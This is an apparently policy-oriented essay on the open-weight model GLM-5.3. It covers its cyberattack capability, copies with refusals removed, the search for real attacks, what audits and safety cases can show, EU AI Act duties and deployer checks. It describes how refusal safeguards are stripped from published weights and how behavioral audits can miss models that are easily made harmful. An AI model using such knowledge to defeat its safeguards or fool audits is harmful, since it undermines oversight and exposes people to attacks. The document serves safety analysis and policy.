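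Most of the danger in GLM-5.3 therefore seems to come from the hacking skill Z.AI trained into it and from the release of its weights. The copies with refusals removed add to that danger, but probably less than one might expect from the fall in the refusal rate from over 90% to under 12%.

### Anthropic's interest, and the defenders' case

Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about GLM-5.3, because it competes with Z.AI. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative, and its report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk observes that the warning can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time." Supporters of open models have financial interests too, as *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes in its account of the dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models.

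Anthropic's interest is a poor reason to reject its measurements, because CAISI and Japan's institute found the same large improvement over GLM-5.2, and the Japanese test ranked GLM-5.3 well above Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. The report's wording is easier to criticize. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.AI released the model "without meaningful safeguards", although Anthropic's own tests recorded a refusal rate of over 90% on clearly harmful requests. According to Vonk, they also leave out the two-week delay. Perhaps they mean safeguards that still work when people have the weights. That standard is defensible, but no leading open-weight model's refusal training is known to meet it, so the same criticism would apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss.

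The other main reply is that defenders benefit. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help people secure their systems. The benefit is greatest for small organizations that would not qualify for a program like the one for Mythos.

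How much this helps depends on how fast people fix what the model finds. Defenders have to write a fix and get it installed everywhere, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Defenders can benefit from open weights without an altered copy, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. GLM-5.3, for example, already builds exploits on request as released.

A writer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." On this view, governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems. That seems right in the long run, given how quickly open models have caught up, but a delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it. While only selected partners had Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities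 in important software and could start fixing them before a similar model was available to everyone.

### The search for real attacks

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in an October 6 post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, that if open-weight models with this much skill were so dangerous, there should be victims. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed." He concluded that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. Blanco (2026) likewise reports in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6.

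*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) responds to strong claims, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Five quiet weeks do count against a prediction of immediate disaster, because people would notice widespread failures of banks or hospitals even if they didn't know which model was responsible.

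They are much weaker evidence against a prediction that ordinary attacks will become more frequent and more effective. Some of the best-known cases came to light because a company that serves a closed model can read its logs. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two reports in which Anthropic documented attackers using AI agents to break into networks. When attackers run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, no company has a record. Investigators may recover the attack code, but code seldom shows which model wrote it. Many victims also take months to discover a break-in, and some never announce it.

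If each serious attack made with GLM-5.3 had a 2% chance of being publicly traced to the model within five weeks, the chance that *n* such attacks all went unattributed would be 0.98 to the power *n*. That is 67% for 20 attacks and under 2% for 200. Nobody knows the real attribution rate, but for any low rate, the lack of public reports is evidence against hundreds of attacks and almost no evidence against a few dozen.

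Within weeks, people were speaking of a "Black October" after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including flaws in the widely used code-hosting service GitLab. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. By then, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand had spent part of a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, discussing whether they had been wrong about open-weight models. On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it." He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and hurried repairs.

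None of this shows whether GLM-5.3 was involved. A disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, as defenders are supposed to do, and the cryptocurrency industry had suffered large thefts for years, as Lambert notes. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 and the improvement in closed models over the same months equally well. Investigators would need some trace of the model to connect an incident to GLM-5.3, and they would need to know which copy the attackers ran to connect it to abliteration.

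Lambert also argues that much work remains after a model has found a flaw. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which is a reason not to treat exploit scores as a forecast of damage. But criminals are already good at tricking people into opening links. Saxe similarly argues that no single task holds back most organized cybercrime, so the bigger change would come from a private AI agent that helps with many tasks at once. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 can do this only some of the time.

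There is some direct evidence that attackers run open-weight models themselves. Japan's institute cites reports of attackers installing such models on hijacked cloud computers, according to 日本時事新聞. These attackers pay nothing for the hardware, which removes one of the main obstacles to using the largest models. The news report does not cover which models were involved, whether anyone had removed their refusals, or what damage followed.

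## What an audit of the original model can still establish

An audit of an open-weight model covers the files its developer released. Many people run altered versions, such as fine-tunes, merges or copies with refusals removed. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, too soon for anyone to have audited them separately. How much the original's audit reveals about such a copy depends on what the auditors measured.

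### Findings that carry over

| Finding about the original | Does it apply to a refusal-removed copy? |
|---|---|
| It refuses nearly all harmful requests | No |
| It resists jailbreaks | No, and the copy rarely needs one |
| It completed a task that it never refused | Almost certainly |
| It failed a task that it never refused | Probably, unless someone has trained the copy further |
| It failed a task that it often refused | Unknown |
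| Its developer left a subject out of the training data | Yes, unless someone has since taught the copy that subject |
| Its advice is cautious and balanced | Unknown until someone tests the copy |

An audit's findings about refusals don't apply to an altered copy, because the alteration removes refusals. CAISI (2026) warned alongside its GLM-5.2 results that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. CAISI also reported capabilities and safeguards separately, so readers can still use the capability results for an altered copy.

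Findings about the original model's abilities are more likely to remain true of an edited copy. In the 2024 tests, abliteration barely changed scores on general knowledge, science and math. Successes are stronger evidence than failures, though. If the original can write a working exploit, an edited copy almost certainly can too. But the copy may succeed where the original failed, because refusals may have caused the failure or the person who altered the copy may have added the missing skill.

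Judgment and tone are harder to predict. Abliteration made two models more optimistic about share prices, on a task neither original had refused. A bank that relied on an audit of the original's advice would have to repeat the audit on the edited copy.

A good refusal record can be misleading even before anyone alters the model. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes models that matched their safety-trained originals on every behavioral audit the researchers tried, although an intervention could still make them harmful. The researchers therefore recommend adding tampering tests to behavioral audits. Outside auditors can always run these tests on open weights but must negotiate access to closed ones.

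*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, and reports that a released model's safety can change with the mode even though the weights stay the same. It also warns that absolute rates from different automated graders are not interchangeable. An auditor comparing the original model with an altered copy should therefore use the same mode and grader for both.

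### A worked example

Suppose auditors ask three models 1,000 hazardous questions. The first is a released model with its refusals intact, and the second is the same model with them removed. The third also lacks refusals, but its developer filtered the hazardous subject out of its training data.

| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
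| Original | 4% | 70% | 2.8% |
| Original without refusals | 95% | 68% | 64.6% |
| Data-filtered, without refusals | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The original model gives 28 correct answers. With its refusals removed, it gives 646, about 23 times as many, even though the edit made it slightly less accurate. The data-filtered model gives 285, less than half as many as the edited model. An auditor who compared the filtered model only with the unedited original would conclude that the filtered one was ten times as dangerous.

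The example assumes, above all, that the model is as accurate on the questions it first refused as on those it answered, apart from the two points lost to the edit. This may be false. The original might have answered only the questions that looked most like ordinary science, and those might also be the easiest. If it kept its 28 correct answers but got only 35% of the 910 newly answered questions right, the total would be

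28 + 0.35 × 910 ≈ 347,

or about 35% instead of 64.6%.

The original's accuracy is also uncertain because it answered only 40 questions, which gives its 70% a 95% margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. Nobody can reliably forecast the second row of the table from the first, so auditors have to remove the refusals and count the answers.

Guessing matters too. If every question had four options, a model that knew nothing would still get 25% of its answers right. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share that it knows is then

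(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75,

which comes to about 57% for the model with its refusals removed and 7% for the filtered one. Filtering would then have removed more knowledge than the raw scores suggest.

Finally, the example gives each model one attempt per question and no reference material. A user who supplied the right papers would get better answers from either model, and the filtered one would probably improve more. The 2025 laboratory trial also showed that a correct answer may not help in practice.

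### "It cannot" and "it will not"

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes several kinds of argument that a developer can use to build one. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could do great harm but behaves well anyway. In a control argument, the developer claims that measures around the system, such as monitoring, prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

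Refusal training supports only the claim that a model will not do harm, and that claim applies to one set of weights in known conditions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies these arguments to AI systems that might manipulate people, limits trustworthiness arguments to the deployment conditions that the safety case specifies. A developer who publishes weights can't specify those conditions, because each user chooses them. The argument also doesn't cover the new model that results when someone removes the refusals.

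Control arguments fail for a similar reason. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample argument that rests partly on the premises that nobody will modify the system to use its harmful capabilities and that nobody will steal its weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, and the first premise becomes very hard to believe.

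The same paper confuses inability with unwillingness in another example. It supports the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" with evidence that safety training makes the system refuse in the scenarios tested. That evidence concerns the unmodified system and does not show what the system could do after someone modified it.

An inability argument can survive publication because it can cover the altered models as well as the original. It needs limits, since people with enough data and computing power can teach almost any model almost anything. The developer has to state which attackers the argument covers and what resources they have. The evidence should then include:

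- tests of hazardous capability after the developer has removed the refusals and confirmed that few remain;
- the same tests after further training on the hazardous subject, and with the documents and search tools that an attacker would have;
- a comparison with what people can do without the model;
- a margin for better techniques that people invent after the release.

In the worked example, the model that scores 64.6% without refusals clearly fails the first test. The filtered model might support an inability argument if its score is close to chance and stays there after retraining.

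*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on a model's inability to cause serious harm, and that later ones will need other arguments once models cross dangerous capability thresholds. A company with a closed model can then turn to controls and trained behavior. A developer who wants to publish weights can't rely on either, and would have to leave the dangerous capability out of the model, show that the release adds little to what people can already get, or keep the weights private.

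Refusal tests are still useful to people who run the original file. A hospital that installs the model on its own servers decides who can change the weights and which filters to use, so it can reasonably rely on those controls and on the model's trained behavior. The developer who published the model can't rely on either for copies that other people run.

### What the frameworks expect before release

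The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which is voluntary, judges an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced group could get from it. It calls adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before release and sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions, including uncensored ones.
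- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

An open-weight model should also count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it or how. The framework weighs this risk against society's ability to withstand harm, such as through good network security or screening of DNA orders. This approach makes more sense for a release in one country than for open weights, which people can download anywhere, including where defenses are weakest.

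Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI held back for two weeks, as an example of staged release. But the zones are of limited use without agreed boundaries, and according to the framework, nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

The European Union's rules have more force. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publishing a model under an open-source license does not exempt its developer from these duties.

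Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Refusal training alone can hardly meet that standard for an open release. Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering the risk acceptable would no longer hold, and the removal of refusals is an obvious such condition for a model whose safety depends on them.

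The appendices in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* set out how to test. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals that lower the capability scores. A developer who followed these rules would have to run something close to a worst-case test.

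The code also lets a signatory rely on an earlier assessment and skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on capability tests, apart from minor differences, and must have no known difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A copy of a dangerous model with its refusals removed could easily meet the condition on scores, but it would fail the one on safeguards.

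In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) also distinguishes between capability and safeguards when it classifies models. A developer may argue that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk category.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. It can also order them to recall a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A recall could remove the official download but not copies people already have. For open-weight models, the testing duties therefore matter most before release.

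### Who answers for an altered copy

The original developer remains the legal "provider" of the model it released, even if another company's site hosts the files. A person who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

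Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that threshold. If cost is a rough guide to computing power, a third of the lowest 2023 estimate for training Llama 2 70B is $1 million, or 5,000 times the $200 that a hobbyist spent on removing its refusals. Neither a small adapter nor abliteration will ever reach the threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications are among the cheapest.

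The Commission chose the threshold because it expected that much computing power to change a model significantly. The threshold works for added knowledge and skills, which usually take a lot of training, but it works badly for removed refusals, because a tiny edit can greatly increase the number of people who can misuse a capable model.

A regulator could still argue that removing refusals from a model that is good at hacking significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the edit used. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the European Commission would judge significance case by case. However, the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. For now, someone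 who publishes an altered copy probably has no provider duties under this part of the act. A hobbyist may have a further defense, since these rules cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

Other European rules may apply to what people build with the copy, because the AI Act regulates finished AI systems separately from models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy study, explains that someone whose modification makes a system "high-risk" may become its provider. High-risk uses include policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. But the duties for these uses do not apply until December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary.

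One new ban depends on safeguards rather than on computing power. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers had until December 2, 2026, to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the ban also covers companies that put a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such content. A company that removed those measures from an image generator and then sold access to it could therefore break the law, however small the edit. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it would not prevent the sale of a text model that explains how to build weapons.

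Gomes adds that companies deploying modified models face liability under the EU's revised rules on defective products, and that people who cause foreseeable harm can face civil or criminal penalties. These laws give companies a reason to be careful, but they do much less to deter anonymous uploaders and people who run a model at home.

None of this settles the legal position in the United States, where California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on advanced AI models. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for models that people modify for harmful purposes.

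### The argument over restricting release

If developers can't protect published weights, they could publish fewer of them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this may move the risk elsewhere rather than reduce it.

His argument starts from unequal access to computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialized chips that AI models run on. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one, adapt it to their own languages and keep their data at home. If developers stop publishing weights, these countries will depend on a few foreign companies.

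Gomes then argues that restriction does not remove the demand. People turn to unapproved tools, to providers in countries with weaker rules, or to smuggled hardware, and outsiders can see less of what they do. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

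The argument about access is strong, but the evidence that risk moves elsewhere is indirect. Chip smuggling shows that people evade limits on hardware, and the survey covered public AI tools that employers had banned. Neither shows what happens when a developer withholds a particular model. Withholding a model matters most when nothing comparable is public, because people then have no equivalent to switch to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the change in risk compared with existing alternatives.

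The best reply to Gomes is that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both choices available while nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is without its refusals. But researchers and poorer countries go without the model in the meantime, so this is a reason to test first rather than to delay indefinitely.

Restrictions also do not have to cover every model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and the context of its release. Gomes expects countries without advanced chips to run smaller models on ordinary servers. Restricting only the few most hazardous models would leave most of those smaller models available, so it would reduce access less than his argument suggests.

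Gomes would rather regulate the hardware. He proposes that new AI chips keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs and report regularly to a licensing body, and that the most capable models run only on approved machines. He acknowledges that older chips without these features would stay in use for years.

The records would cover only training runs above a set size, so, like the EU's one-third threshold, they would miss the removal of refusals. Allowing the strongest models to run only on approved machines would also restrict open weights, because people could no longer copy and use those models freely. This restriction might be better than keeping the weights secret, because more countries could have a say in the rules. Gomes is less opposed to restriction than his title suggests. He mainly objects to restriction without supervised alternatives, such as subsidized access to monitored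 cloud services.

### What deployers should check

Companies often build on a fine-tuned model from a public site without repeating the original developer's safety work, which *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) calls a supply-chain risk. A company that does this needs to know exactly what it is running. It should record:

- the base model and its exact version;
- every adapter and merge, and how strongly each one applies;
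- the numerical precision and the file that formats instructions;
- the standing instructions, thinking mode, tools and filters.

The company should store a cryptographic hash of each file as well as the model's name, because uploaders can mislabel or replace files. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. A matching hash shows that the file in use is the one the company tested, but not that the file is safe.

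The company should then test the assembled system, since two adapters that are safe separately can weaken refusals together. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them too. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models from five families for everyday tasks raised the average success rate of attacks on their safeguards from 32.2% to 39.9%. The fine-tuned models averaged 90.1% accuracy on those tasks. Adding a safety adapter lowered the attack success rate to 28.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged, so a company that finds such damage may be able to repair it.

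The company should also use more than one safety benchmark. *SafeTune* (2026) cites an audit of published models in which results differed between benchmarks even within a model family. If the system gives advice or makes decisions, the company should test the original and altered models on the same cases from its own work and compare the answers. It should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes a component.

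Testing whether a model could help someone make a virus is mainly a job for whoever publishes the weights or offers the public access to a very capable model. Most companies don't need to do it. A company that uses a model internally mainly needs to know how its system handles its own users and data, and it can add filters that nobody outside can remove. If it can't establish which model and adapters went into a file, it can't rely on anyone's audit of an original model, and should either test the file as an unknown model or choose another.
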